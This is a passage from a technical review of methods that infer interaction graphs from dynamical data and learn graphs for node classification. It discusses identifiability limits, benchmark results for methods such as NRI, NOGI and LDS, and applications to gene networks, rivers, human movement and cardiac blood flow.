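| Oscillators | 85.0 | 58.3 | 91.8 | 68.5 |

SIHA's advantage depends on its training data, which include the trajectories of the particles that are later hidden. Without them, its estimates were much worse. The method therefore suits tasks like tracking a ball that a camera sometimes loses sight of, but not searching for a planet nobody has ever seen. Even with this training, when five particles on springs were hidden, it correctly classified only 57% of the edges between hidden particles.

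Missing entities are sometimes less harmful. When Sun and colleagues hid 30% of the balls in their spring system, NOGI still recovered the edges among the rest perfectly. Their graphs were sparse and all the data came from one graph, which probably made the task easier. Hiding the velocity of every ball instead reduced the AUPRC to 0.05. Successive positions still reveal velocity, so NOGI probably failed because it predicts from a single moment.

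Gill and Li (2025), in *Identifying Network Structure of Linear Dynamical Systems*, study all the networks that fit a partial set of measurements. In simulations of random networks, observing just over 6% of the nodes was enough to classify about 99% of the edges correctly. This is encouraging, but accuracy can be high for sparse networks even when a method misses many real edges, because most possible edges are absent.

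### Different graphs with the same dependencies

Recording everything is still not enough if the data have no time order. Biologists often destroy a cell in order to measure its genes, so they get one snapshot per cell. Suppose the activities of genes A, B and C are all correlated, but A provides no further information about C once B is known. At least three graphs imply this pattern:

- A → B → C
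- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

Without further assumptions, no number of snapshots can distinguish the graphs. Switching off A would help, because B and C would respond only in the first graph. Recordings over time also help, since causes come before their effects, unless the influence passes from one gene to the next between two measurements.

Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that knowing how objects are related does not remove this ambiguity. If at least one type of object or relation has more than one observed attribute, then for any true model there is another that matches every observation of a scene but predicts a different result for some intervention. For example, a machine's temperature and vibration may rise together because the heat causes the vibration or because the vibration causes the heat, so a correct list of the connections between machines does not determine whether cooling one would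 stop it vibrating.

### Entities that move together

In the example with a + b = 2, the problem arose because x₁ and x₂ were always equal. Interactions within a system can cause the same problem. In *Bayesian hypergraph inference from scarce and noisy dynamical observations*, Tang, Srikrishnan and Kulik (2026) simulated oscillators that synchronize through their interactions. The stronger the interactions, the sooner all the oscillators had the same phase, and the less information the data contained about which oscillator was influencing which. Although ten oscillators have ten phases, the observations were confined to a nearly one-dimensional region.

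Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, prove a related result about models in which one variable changes the effect of another. When the data vary in too few directions, different sets of such effects can match on all the observed data but differ elsewhere. To check for this, they propose estimating how many independent directions the data vary in before fitting the model, then fitting it twice from different random starting points.

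They applied these checks to three real datasets. Financial volatility varied in too few directions for any recovery. Air-quality measurements from Beijing and development indicators both varied enough, but the two fits found similar effects in the air-quality data and disagreed on the development indicators. Disagreement between fits is a good reason to distrust a graph, while agreement is weaker evidence in its favour because two fits can share the same mistake, such as leaving out the same variable.

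### Interactions among three or more entities

A method that looks only for pairs will try to explain a three-way interaction with edges. Tang and colleagues show that even a method that looks for both can confuse them. In their simulation, oscillators j and k together influence oscillator i through the term

sin(θⱼ + θₖ − 2θᵢ + φ) − sin φ

where the θs are phases and φ is a constant. When the phases are close together, this is approximately

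cos φ × [(θⱼ − θᵢ) + (θₖ − θᵢ)]

which is also what two ordinary edges, from j to i and from k to i, would produce. The three-way interaction differs from them only in smaller terms. With φ = π/4, as in their experiments, and a total phase difference of 0.1, the next term is about 5% as large as the first.

Their method detects three-way interactions from these smaller terms but still reports the two edges, whether or not they exist. The reported edges are correct if every pair in a three-way interaction also shares a real edge. To test what happens otherwise, Tang and colleagues moved twelve three-way interactions among 15 oscillators onto pairs without edges. The AUPRC for ordinary edges fell as more pairs lacked edges, and it fell faster when the three-way interactions were strong. The data were plentiful and had little noise, so better measurements would not have solved the problem. The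 ambiguity comes from approximating an unknown rule by the first few terms of a series. Someone who knew the exact form of both kinds of interaction could use the whole formula to separate them.

### What further assumptions and data can settle

Sparsity is the most common extra assumption. Suppose each node in a network of 100 has at most four incoming edges. With exact measurements and known forms of influence, eight suitably varied experiments can identify which nodes send to a given node, whereas 99 would be necessary without the assumption. But assuming sparsity can lead to the wrong graph. When a + b = 2 was all that was known, preferring fewer edges would have led to one edge of strength 2, although there were really two of strength 1. The first experiment would have been enough to find the right graph if every edge had been known to have strength 1.

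Sharing the rule across nodes also helps find the graph. If each node can have its own parameters, a node whose activity falls quickly might have a fast natural decay or a neighbour that suppresses it. If all nodes decay at the same rate, only an edge can explain the fast fall. In Zambelli and colleagues' simulations, sharing these parameters raised the AUPRC from 0.5 to 0.8, and more data did not remove the false edges that appeared without sharing. But the simulated nodes did have the same parameters. If they had not, the method would have had to add false edges to explain the differences between them.

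Recording a system under varied conditions provides new equations rather than repeating old ones. *Learning effective models from network dynamics data with multiple initial conditions* reports that a second recording from a new starting state reduced the error most, and that recordings beyond the third added little. Zambelli and colleagues found that recordings of a system that was still settling were more useful than recordings made after it had settled.

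Interventions can distinguish between graphs that no passive recording can tell apart. In a chain from node 1 through node 2 to node 3, pushing node 1 eventually moves node 3, but not if node 2 is held still. This shows that there is no direct edge from node 1 to node 3, however infrequently the system is observed.

An experimenter may not have to intervene on every node to determine the graph. *One Intervention per Component is Enough* (2026) covers linear systems with random disturbances, observed only at steady state. A component here is a group of nodes that can all affect one another, directly or through others. If the graph is connected and has a single root, intervening on one node per component is enough, except in certain degenerate cases. One intervention would therefore be enough for a hundred genes in a single feedback loop, while a chain of a hundred genes without loops would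 need an intervention on every gene.

Where the interventions take place also matters. Vizuete and Hendrickx (2025), in *Path-Based Conditions for the Identifiability of Non-additive Nonlinear Networks with Full Measurements*, study networks without loops in which the effects of a node's inputs need not add up. If a node has two inputs, the experimenter must control two nodes whose signals reach those inputs by routes with no node in common. Otherwise, the experimenter cannot vary the inputs independently. For polynomial rules, they prove that identification is impossible without such routes. The condition is not necessary when the effects add up.

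### Assumptions about the form of the graph

A learner can also have expectations about a graph's overall shape. In *The Discovery of Structural Form*, Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008) describe a program that chooses among eight forms: separate clusters, chains, orders, rings, hierarchies, trees, grids and cylinders. They define the basic forms with graph grammars, which are rules for growing a graph by splitting its nodes. In the chain grammar, a node splits into two linked nodes, one keeping the left neighbour and the other the right. In the tree grammar, a node splits into two branches below a new junction. A grid combines two chains, and a cylinder combines a chain with a ring.

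The program looks for the form F and the particular graph S that are most probable given the data D:

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

All forms start with the same probability P(F). P(S | F) is zero if the form's grammar cannot produce the graph, and otherwise it decreases as the graph gains nodes. P(D | S) is high when objects that are close together in the graph have similar features. When two forms fit equally well, the formula favours the more restrictive one. For example, every chain is also a grid, but there are many more grids than chains, so any particular chain has a lower probability under the grid form.

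The program used lists of features to arrange animals in a tree, votes to arrange Supreme Court judges in a chain from liberal to conservative, and people's judgements of similarity to arrange colours in a ring. The form it chose also depended on the amount of data. It chose separate clusters when it had five features per animal and a tree when it had twenty.

Most of these graphs describe similarity rather than influence. Two judges who are neighbours in the chain vote alike, but neither necessarily affects the other. *Fundamental Dynamical Units for Physics-Informed Structural Inference from Perturbation Time-Series* applies a similar idea to interaction graphs by building every candidate network from three-node patterns whose edges either promote or suppress activity. Such a prior greatly reduces the number of graphs to consider, but it will mislead the learner if the real network is unlikely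 under it.

When several graphs remain plausible, a learner can keep all of them. Zambelli and colleagues sampled many graphs that fitted their data and averaged the predictions. They then removed nodes from the simulated network and compared the predicted changes in the other nodes with the actual changes. The correlation was 0.98 for the averaged predictions and 0.80 for those of the single most probable graph.

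## How well graph recovery works beyond its original test systems

NRI and NOGI recovered many graphs almost perfectly, but in simulations chosen by the researchers who developed them. In practice, a method may have to handle a new graph, a larger system, a different rule, poorer measurements or real recordings, and success with one of these is weak evidence of success with the others. Applying a trained model to a new system is also a harder test than retraining the method from scratch, but most comparisons retrain it.

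### Reusing a learned rule

The smallest change is a new graph with the same rule. NRI succeeded at this with ten particles connected by springs, where almost every test graph was absent from training. NOGI also recovered graphs with hubs better when it reused a rule learned from ten neurons on a graph without hubs. Sun and colleagues then tried a rule learned from 100 neurons, which raised the AUPRC on ten neurons with hubs from 0.71 to almost 1.00. On 100 neurons, however, the reused rule gave an AUPRC of 0.887, slightly below the 0.894 from training NOGI from scratch.

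The rule therefore works on graphs of other sizes and shapes. But the neurons followed the same equations throughout, so this doesn't show whether the rule works for other dynamics.

The ability to recognise influence in general, for example from one series repeatedly changing shortly before another, might carry over to new kinds of system, even though a rule for springs would not be expected to predict neurons. A model could perhaps learn this ability by training on many kinds of dynamics. The amortised method of Löwe and colleagues goes part of the way, because one encoder handles many graphs, but each encoder was trained and tested on the same kind of system. Neither of the two large simulated benchmarks described below includes a model pretrained on many domains and then applied unchanged to a new one.

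### Eleven kinds of graph

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Structural Inference Methods for Interacting Dynamical Systems with Synthetic Data*, compared 13 methods. They generated graphs of 15 to 250 nodes with the statistical properties of 11 kinds of real network, from food webs to blood vessels, and simulated two kinds of dynamics on them. In the first, springs connect balls in a two-dimensional box, and the data give each ball's position and velocity (four numbers). The second, NetSims, is a simple model of brain activity in which each node has only one number:

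dxᵢ/dt = 0.1 × ( Σⱼ xⱼ − xᵢ )

The sum covers all the nodes that send to node i. The tests stopped at 100 nodes because larger graphs would have taken too long, and they still used more than 263,000 GPU hours. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the 11 kinds of graph, averaged over all sizes. Partial correlation measures how strongly two series are still correlated after accounting for the other series.

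| Graphs modelled on | NRI, springs | NRI, NetSims | Partial correlation, NetSims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain networks | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Blood vessels | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gene coexpression | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Gene regulation | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Social networks | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Food webs | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Atmospheric chemistry | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On NetSims, partial correlation beat NRI on all 11 kinds of graph and scored above 0.90 on nine of them. Wang and colleagues attribute the neural methods' better results on springs to richer data, with four numbers per node instead of one. This is plausible, but partial correlation's success also depends on the dynamics. The two simulations follow different equations, and NetSims is linear, which suits partial correlation well. On Sun and colleagues' four systems, which include oscillators and neurons, its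 AUPRC was never above 0.14 at 100 nodes.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that deep learning excels with multi-dimensional data. The benchmark shows that neural methods do better on springs than on NetSims, but it doesn't compare them with other methods on springs, because the eight methods that do not use deep learning accept only one number per node.

The benchmark may understate what neural methods can do on NetSims, for two reasons. Wang and colleagues tuned one of these methods, RCSI, on springs with 15 nodes and used the same settings everywhere. Each set of trajectories also came from a single graph, which leaves NRI's encoder with no advantage.

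Graph size mattered much more for the neural methods. As graphs grew from 15 to 100 nodes, NRI's average AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.81 on springs and from 0.66 to 0.57 on NetSims, while partial correlation stayed at about 0.93. The decline was sometimes abrupt. On NetSims with brain-like graphs, NRI scored at least 0.99 at 15 and 30 nodes, slightly better than partial correlation, but only 0.76 at 50 nodes. In a simulation of charged particles, where the task was to tell attraction from repulsion, its score fell from 0.72 with 15 particles to 0.64 with 100.

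Most methods did better on graphs with few edges per node and long paths between nodes. However, Wang and colleagues reported only AUROC, which can make a method look more accurate than it is on sparse graphs.

### Noise, gaps and simulated brain scans

The same benchmark tested the effect of measurement noise on NetSims with brain-like graphs. With 15 nodes and noise-free data, NRI scored 0.998. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced its score to 0.73, and tripling the noise reduced it to 0.51, almost chance. Partial correlation's score fell only from 0.96 to 0.91, even at the highest noise level of 0.1.

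NOGI's noise tolerance depends on the system. On 100 balls connected by springs, its AUPRC was still 0.84 when the signal had only about three times the power of the noise. On oscillators, it did better than its competitors when the signal had 1,000 times the power of the noise, and slightly worse than AIDD at 100 times. At about 30 times and below, no method recovered the oscillators' graph. No method recovered the neurons' graph at any noise level.

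NOGI recovers graphs better than AIDD when observations are missing. When Sun and colleagues randomly removed 95% of the time points from the spring data, NOGI still had an AUPRC of 0.87, while AIDD's was 0.39.

Sun and colleagues also tested NOGI on Netsim, a collection of 28 simulated functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) datasets with 5 to 50 brain regions. (These data differ from the NetSims data in the benchmark.) fMRI measures blood oxygen, which follows nerve activity only indirectly and with a delay, so NOGI has to infer connections from a blurred signal. They left out one dataset because its graph varies between subjects. On the other 27, NOGI's AUPRC averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.57 to 1.00. SCOTCH, an earlier continuous-time method, scored lower on every dataset and averaged about 0.56.

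This is good evidence that NOGI works beyond the four systems it was developed on. However, the evidence comes from simulated datasets, whose exact graphs are known only because they are simulated. A graph recovered from a real brain scan can't be scored this way, because no one has a complete list of the connections in a living person's brain.

### Chaotic systems and climate models

*CausalDynamics* (Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with 5,342 graphs. The true graph has an edge from x to y if the equation for the rate of change of y contains x. The simplest systems are chaotic and have three variables. Others link up to ten nodes, some of them driven by chaotic systems, and the last group comes from two idealised models of the atmosphere and ocean.

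They tested seven methods, but not NRI or NOGI. The table shows four of the seven, with AUROC before the slash and AUPRC after it. PCMCI+ tests whether two series still depend on each other after accounting for other likely causes. TSCI reconstructs the shape of a system's motion from each series and checks how well one shape predicts another. NGC and CUTS+ use neural networks to detect Granger causality.

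| Systems | PCMCI+ | TSCI | NGC | CUTS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables | 0.47 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.68 | 0.50 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.68 |
| Ten linked nodes | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| Ten linked nodes, with noise | 0.66 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| Linked nodes, hidden common causes | 0.56 / 0.20 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.50 / 0.17 |
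| Linked nodes, delayed effects | 0.55 / 0.23 | 0.53 / 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.20 |
| Atmosphere and ocean | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.58 / 0.84 | 0.49 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.81 |
| El Niño | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.49 / 0.81 |

Herdeanu and colleagues conclude that simpler methods outperform many advanced neural ones. The table supports this for the linked systems, but even the best scores there are modest, and hidden causes or delays bring them close to chance. The neural methods scored almost exactly 0.50 throughout. A method gets this score if it ranks all pairs equally, for instance by predicting every possible edge. The cause may therefore be poor tuning, a badly chosen threshold, or an inability to learn.

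Scores were highest for the climate models, but the El Niño graphs are so dense that guessing alone gives an AUPRC of about 0.81. No method recovered them better than guessing.

### What counts as the true graph outside simulation

To score a method on real data, researchers need a reference graph from another source. Its quality varies a great deal between domains.

| Data | Source of the "true" graph | How reliable it is |
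|---|---|---|
| River flow | A map of which stations lie downstream of which | High, though a small tributary may have little measurable effect on a large river |
| Gene activity | A database of known and suspected links between proteins | Low, because a link need not mean that one gene regulates the other, or does so in the cells studied |
| Gene activity | Experiments that find where regulatory proteins attach to DNA | Moderate, because a protein can attach near a gene without changing its activity |
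| Gene activity | Experiments that switch genes off and record what changes | High for the existence of an effect, but the effect may pass through other genes |
| Walking, basketball, blood flow | None | Researchers can check only the predictions and whether the graph looks plausible |

A low score against a poor reference is hard to interpret, since either the method or the reference could be wrong. A high score would be more informative, because a method is unlikely to match a flawed reference by accident.

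### Gene networks

Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes one real dataset, from cells changing from one type to another over a week. The reference graph has 36 genes and 103 edges and comes from STRING, a database of protein associations. The 13 methods had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.57. NRI scored 0.52, Löwe and colleagues' method 0.51 and partial correlation 0.55. On NetSims graphs of similar size, partial correlation averaged 0.94.

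Wang and colleagues point out that measurement noise alone does not explain the failure, because several of the methods had worked well on noisy simulated data. They suggest that there may be too little data, that the cells may be too complex, or that the reference graph may be wrong. The data also contain only one snapshot of each cell, so the researchers created 577 artificial trajectories by statistically matching cells between five time points and filling in the gaps. The methods may therefore have been looking for influences in changes that never happened.

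*Simulation-free Structure Learning for Stochastic Population Dynamics* (El Rimawi-Fine, Stecklov and colleagues, 2025) presents StructureFlow, a method that models how a whole population of cells shifts between snapshots instead of following individual cells. Its first layer of weights serves as the graph. It also learns from knockouts, experiments that disable a gene. On six simulated gene systems, it was consistently among the best methods. On two of them, its AUPRC was about 0.70 to 0.80, while a linear method that did well on the other four scored 0.32 to 0.42.

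StructureFlow's advantage largely disappeared on real stem cells. It inferred a network of 103 genes from knockout data, but the reference network, based on protein attachment to DNA, covered the outgoing edges of only 18 of them. StructureFlow was competitive with the best existing methods, but results varied so much between training runs that El Rimawi-Fine and colleagues decline to rank the methods.

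StructureFlow also predicted how cells would respond to three knockouts left out of training, which tests a world model without needing a reference graph. Compared with a similar model that infers no graph, its error was 3% lower on one measure of the difference between predicted and actual populations, but about 50% higher on another. The result is disappointing because a graph should be most useful for predicting interventions, though three knockouts are too few to settle the question.

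*CausalBench* (2022) uses gene knockouts to score predicted graphs. It contains more than 400,000 samples from cells in which researchers disturbed particular genes. If a method predicts an edge from gene A to gene B, disturbing A should change the activity of B. The benchmark measures how well the predicted edges capture strong effects and how many real effects the method misses. The test does not require a biologist to supply a complete graph, but it cannot distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through a third gene.

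Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them, and methods based on causal theory did no better than those without it. This conflicts with results on synthetic data. The proofs that interventions can distinguish between graphs still hold, because they concern ideal data and known forms of influence, but the methods available in 2022 could not use interventions to infer better gene networks. Methods may have improved since then. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a later contest to infer gene networks from the same type of data.

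### Rivers

River flow offers a much cleaner test. *CausalRivers* (2025) provides flow measurements from 666 usable stations in one river network and 494 in another. Water that passes an upstream station later reaches the stations below it, so a map gives both the edges and their directions. A third dataset covers a flood on part of the first network.

Recovering the graph from flow measurements is hard even when the rivers are mapped. A storm can raise two neighbouring rivers at once, although neither flows into the other, and a method that receives only the flow measurements has no data on the rain. The delay between stations also depends on their distance and the speed of the water.

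Herdeanu and colleagues report that *CausalRivers*, like their own benchmark, found simpler methods outperforming deep learning. This is stronger evidence than the failures on gene data, because an incorrect reference graph is unlikely to explain poor results on rivers.

### Walking and basketball

Kipf and colleagues applied NRI to two kinds of recorded human movement. The first dataset tracks 31 joints of one person walking. They trained the model on 11 walks and tested it on seven others. Over long predictions, the model made smaller errors with the inferred graph than with every joint connected to every other.

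The skeleton worked poorly as the graph for a body, though it seems the natural choice. With four edge types and a preference for sparse graphs, NRI instead learned a type of edge that mostly connected one hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand. The favoured hand depended on the phase of the step. Inferring a new graph at every time step greatly improved the predictions, even though training had assumed a fixed graph.

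The learned edges between the hands are useful for prediction because the arms swing in a coordinated rhythm. They probably do not show that one hand moves the other, since the nervous system, which the recording does not include, controls both. If someone held the walker's left hand still, a model that treated the edge as a direct influence might wrongly predict that the right hand would stop too. The skeleton's edges do correspond to real mechanical links, but information about the rhythm has to pass through many joints between the hands.

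The basketball data consist of 12,000 four-second recordings of the pick and roll, a move in which one attacker blocks a defender to free the teammate with the ball. The five nodes are the ball, the two attackers and their two defenders. NRI predicted the players' paths better than a recurrent network did, but only as well as a model using the complete graph. Because there are only 20 possible directed edges, choosing among them may have helped little.

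One learned edge type mostly connected the ball and the player holding it to everyone else, while the other mostly connected the remaining three players. Kipf and colleagues see this as meaningful structure, since the ball and its handler are central to the move. The grouping is plausible, but its accuracy is unknown because nobody had recorded which players were reacting to which.

### Vortices in blood

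A recent medical application shows how hard it is to evaluate a graph without a reference. In *Learning Disease-Sensitive Latent Interaction Graphs From Noisy Cardiac Flow Measurements*, Patel, Grujic and colleagues (2026) treat the vortices in flowing blood as nodes and use a modified version of NRI to infer which ones interact. Their version handles vortices that appear and disappear, which is a problem for most methods in this field. They also supply an estimate of how strongly each vortex should affect another, based on its size, its rotation and the distance between them.

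Patel and colleagues trained separate models on 48 simulations of a narrowed aorta, 105 simulations of bulging brain arteries and 26 ultrasound scans of a single sheep's heart, removed from the animal and connected to a pump. There is no list of true interactions for any of these, so they instead calculated the entropy of the edge probabilities, which is high when the probabilities don't clearly indicate which vortices interact. They then checked whether the entropy changed with disease severity or the level of pump support.

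The rank correlation between entropy and severity had a magnitude of 0.96 for the aorta, 0.91 for the brain arteries and 0.94 for the heart, where 1 means a perfectly consistent trend. But the encoder receives the severity as an input and multiplies its edge scores by a function of it, so the model could produce this correlation without learning anything about disease from the blood flow.

The controls suggest that the severity input is responsible for much of the effect. For the brain arteries, models without it had an average correlation of 0.02, and none of five training runs showed a significant relationship. For the aorta, neither the original NRI nor the new model without this input showed one. Removing the input also reduced the squared error of the predicted vortex paths from 0.015 to 0.011.

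Patel and colleagues argue that the model does more than copy its input. For example, when they supplied the width of an artery's neck instead of the volume of its bulge, the entropy did not follow the neck width. When given the volume, the model produced entropies that also correlated with most other measures of the bulge's shape, but several of those measures are strongly correlated with volume. Changing the supplied severity by a fixed amount altered the entropy of severe cases but hardly affected mild ones, so the model combines the input with information about the flow. These results don't establish that the inferred edges are correct. A more basic problem with using the entropy as a diagnostic marker is that a doctor would have to know how severe the disease is before the model could calculate it.

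## Learning a graph to improve classification

Someone sorting scientific papers by subject needs only a graph that makes the labels more accurate. An edge between two genetics papers that never cite each other can be useful, because a graph network can then combine the evidence from both. Research with this aim is usually called graph structure learning. A method that succeeds at it has not necessarily recovered a true interaction graph, which a doctor would need to learn which vortices in a heart interact.

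Most of this work uses a graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple graph network in which each node averages its neighbours' vectors with its own. Suppose a genetics paper has unusual vocabulary, so its words alone give it a genetics score of 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. If it has edges to four typical genetics papers that each score 0.8, the average is (0.4 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 5 = 0.72, and the network labels it correctly. Edges to any other four genetics papers with the same scores would give the same result.

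### Learning edges from validation error

Franceschi, Niepert and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks*, presented a method called LDS that learns the graph and the network's weights together. It keeps a table θ with a probability for every possible edge, and samples graphs A from this table. For Cora, a standard set of 2,708 papers in seven subjects, the table has more than seven million entries. With so many numbers to adjust, a learner could easily find edges that produce the right labels for the training papers and for no others. LDS therefore uses separate labelled papers for the weights w and the edge probabilities:

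- w minimises the average of L(w, A), the error on the training papers.
- θ minimises the average of F(w_θ, A), the error on the validation papers, where w_θ stands for the weights that training produces with graphs sampled from θ.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Give every supplied edge a probability of 1 and every other edge 0. If there is no supplied graph, start by connecting each paper to the 10 or 20 papers with the most similar words.
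2. Sample a graph and adjust the weights to reduce the training error. Do this several times.
3. Estimate how a small change in each edge probability would alter the validation error, including its effect on the weights during the steps just taken.
4. Adjust the probabilities, keep them between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

As in NRI, step 3 has no exact gradient because the edges are sampled. LDS calculates the gradient as if each sampled value were the edge's probability. This biases the estimate, but training still made progress. Leaving out the effect on the weights gave much worse results.

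Without any citations, LDS labelled 71.5% of Cora's test papers correctly, compared with 66.5% for a GCN on a fixed graph linking similar papers and 56.1% for an ordinary network without a graph. With all the citations, LDS reached 84.1% and outperformed a GCN that used the citations unchanged. Adding random edges to the GCN's graph did not help, so the choice of edges mattered. On average, LDS gave edges between papers on the same subject 10 to 100 times the probability of other edges. Franceschi and colleagues conclude that, on the datasets they studied, this general pattern seems to matter more than finding the exact edges.

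### Building edges from similarity

Most later methods use a network to turn each node into a vector, rather than adjusting a separate number for every pair of nodes. They compute the inner product of every two vectors and connect each node to the K nodes with which it has the highest inner products. This works if similar nodes tend to have the same label.

It can also produce a lot of redundant edges. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Informative Graph Structure Learning*, found that two such methods did best on Cora after adding 36 and 28 times as many edges as the original graph had. Adding fewer than about four times as many could reduce accuracy. The reason is that nodes similar to a given node are also similar to one another. If N neighbours all have a cosine similarity of at least ε with a node (1 means that two vectors point the same way), the average similarity among the neighbours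 is at least

(Nε² − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

For 20 neighbours with a similarity of 0.9, this is 0.8, so the twentieth neighbour adds little that the others have not already supplied.

Han and colleagues' method, InGSL, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight that favours neighbours with new information. They added it to six existing methods and removed 30% or 50% of the learned edges. On five datasets, InGSL gave higher accuracy than ordinary similarity-based selection in every comparison, except where the underlying method ran out of memory. With half the edges removed, the gains ranged from less than 0.2 to 11 percentage points.

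### Repairing a supplied graph

A learner can also start from a supplied graph that contains errors. *GSLB* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a program that changes edges to do as much damage as possible. When it altered 20% of Cora's edges, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 62.0%, while STABLE, a method that learns a new graph, reached 76.4%. On a network of political blogs, the GCN's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 68.2%, while that of another method, SUBLIME, fell only from 95.3% to 92.6%.

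This is a good practical reason to learn a graph, but not every method succeeds. ProGNN scored 61.1% on the damaged Cora graph, slightly less than the GCN that used the damaged edges unchanged.

### How often learned graphs helped in 2023

Early studies used different datasets, splits and amounts of tuning. *OpenGSL* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods under the same conditions on ten datasets. The methods beat a GCN on the original graph in 45 of the 107 combinations of method and dataset that finished within the memory and time limits. The scores below are percentage accuracy, except for Questions and Minesweeper, where they are AUROC times 100.

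| Dataset | Edges between nodes with the same label | GCN, original graph | Best learned graph | Methods ahead of the GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81% | 82.0 | 84.6 | 7 of 13 |
| Citeseer | 74% | 71.3 | 75.2 | 9 of 13 |
| Pubmed | 80% | 79.0 | 82.8 | 7 of 12 |
| Questions | 84% | 75.8 | 74.5 | 0 of 4 |
| Minesweeper | 68% | 78.3 | 79.6 | 1 of 10 |
| BlogCatalog | 40% | 76.1 | 95.3 | 8 of 13 |
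| Flickr | 24% | 61.6 | 89.9 | 8 of 12 |
| Amazon-ratings | 38% | 45.2 | 50.1 | 5 of 10 |
| Roman-empire | 5% | 70.4 | 65.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Wiki-cooc | 34% | 92.0 | 91.3 | 0 of 10 |

Most of the large gain on BlogCatalog makes up for a weakness of the GCN. APPNP, a different graph network, scored 93.7% on the original graph and 95.4% on the one that SUBLIME had learned. Learning a graph also takes a lot of computing time. On Cora, the slowest method took 190 times as long as the GCN.

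Li and colleagues compared 16 methods on 20 datasets and reached a more favourable conclusion. They report that learned graphs generally improve the labelling of nodes, especially when most of the original edges join nodes with different labels. Their own results for a network without any graph undermine this:

| Dataset | GCN, original graph | Best method that refines the graph | Network without a graph |
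|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 47.8 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| Texas | 57.8 | 77.0 | 80.3 |
| Wisconsin | 57.5 | 78.8 | 84.7 |
| Actor | 30.0 | 33.6 | 35.5 |

On these four datasets, learning a graph mostly undid the harm of using the original one, and ignoring the edges worked at least as well.

In *Rethinking Structure Learning For Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much the learned graph itself contributes. They added graph learning to four standard networks and removed it from eight methods designed around it. Neither change significantly affected accuracy. In their experiments, the improvement came from the pretrained node vectors that these methods use to build their graphs. They argue that a graph built from a set of vectors cannot add any information about the labels that isn't already in the vectors.

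Cora is an exception. In Li and colleagues' tests without citations, a network that used only each paper's words scored 58.6%, a GCN on a graph made from the same words scored 66.1%, and the best learned graph reached 73.7%. Averaging over similar papers probably helps because it spreads a few known labels to many unlabelled papers. Li and colleagues found that learned graphs were particularly useful when labels were scarce. But a GCN using the real citations scored 81.5%, well above the best learned graph.

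### Benchmarks that barely need their graphs

Outperforming the original graph is weak evidence that a learned graph is good if the original was of little use for the task. In *Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks*, Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) tested three graph networks on three sets of molecules. They ran each network with both the real chemical bonds and a Cayley graph, a fixed, regular pattern of edges that contains no information about the task. The Cayley graph matched or beat the bonds in five of the nine experiments.

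Each result averages only three runs, with standard deviations of up to 12 points, so the individual comparisons are weak. On the dataset BBBP, all three networks scored 2.5 to 8.4 points higher with the bonds. A Cayley graph also provides short routes between nodes, which reduces over-squashing, so a network might do well with it even if the bonds matter. The experiment shows that a good score on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a network has used the bonds, but it doesn't show that bonds are irrelevant to chemistry.

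Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest that a graph can describe the data naturally and still be wrong for the task. For example, a paper's wording may indicate its subject better than its citations do, and a flat diagram of a molecule omits the three-dimensional arrangement of its atoms. They also found that small design choices can matter more than the graph. On the Roman-empire dataset, a basic GCN scored 44.4%, while the published score for a version with extra layers was 73.7%. Zhou and colleagues tested ten methods on this dataset, and eight scored above 44.4%, although none beat the GCN in their comparison.

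Von Moos and colleagues (2026) separate node features from graph structure more carefully. They trained ensembles of decision trees on 26 datasets, using various combinations of three inputs: the sum of all node features, features summed over neighbours without learned weights, and graph invariants such as the radius. On BACE, another molecular dataset, the sum of all node features alone did as well as neighbour features and invariants together. On QM9, also a molecular dataset, adding invariants brought large gains. On new datasets about maximum flow through a network, the trees outperformed every published model, including graph networks. Structure was useful for some tasks, but specialised networks did not always make the best use of it. Von Moos and colleagues caution that gains from combining features and invariants can't be attributed directly to structure.

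### Why accuracy cannot show that the edges are meaningful

Even a large, carefully measured gain from a learned graph would not show that its edges correspond to anything. In the genetics example, any four typical papers on the subject raised the score to 0.72. If there are 99 such papers, there are about 3.8 million ways to choose four, and the labels give no reason to prefer one over another.

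In a system of springs, cutting a spring can reveal that an edge is wrong. Classifying papers involves no such intervention, so an arbitrary edge between two papers on the same subject never causes a mistake that would show the edge is arbitrary.

Franceschi and colleagues found that LDS often gave higher probabilities to citations they had hidden from it. But 81% of Cora's citations join papers on the same subject, so a learner that only connected papers by subject would also favour real citations to some extent.

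### Tasks where the graph matters

*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) addresses several of these problems with 38 datasets from areas such as social networks, circuit design and optimisation. It provides standard splits, tuning scripts and baselines that ignore all edges, so readers can see whether the graph helps. Some test sets contain later data or larger graphs than the training sets.

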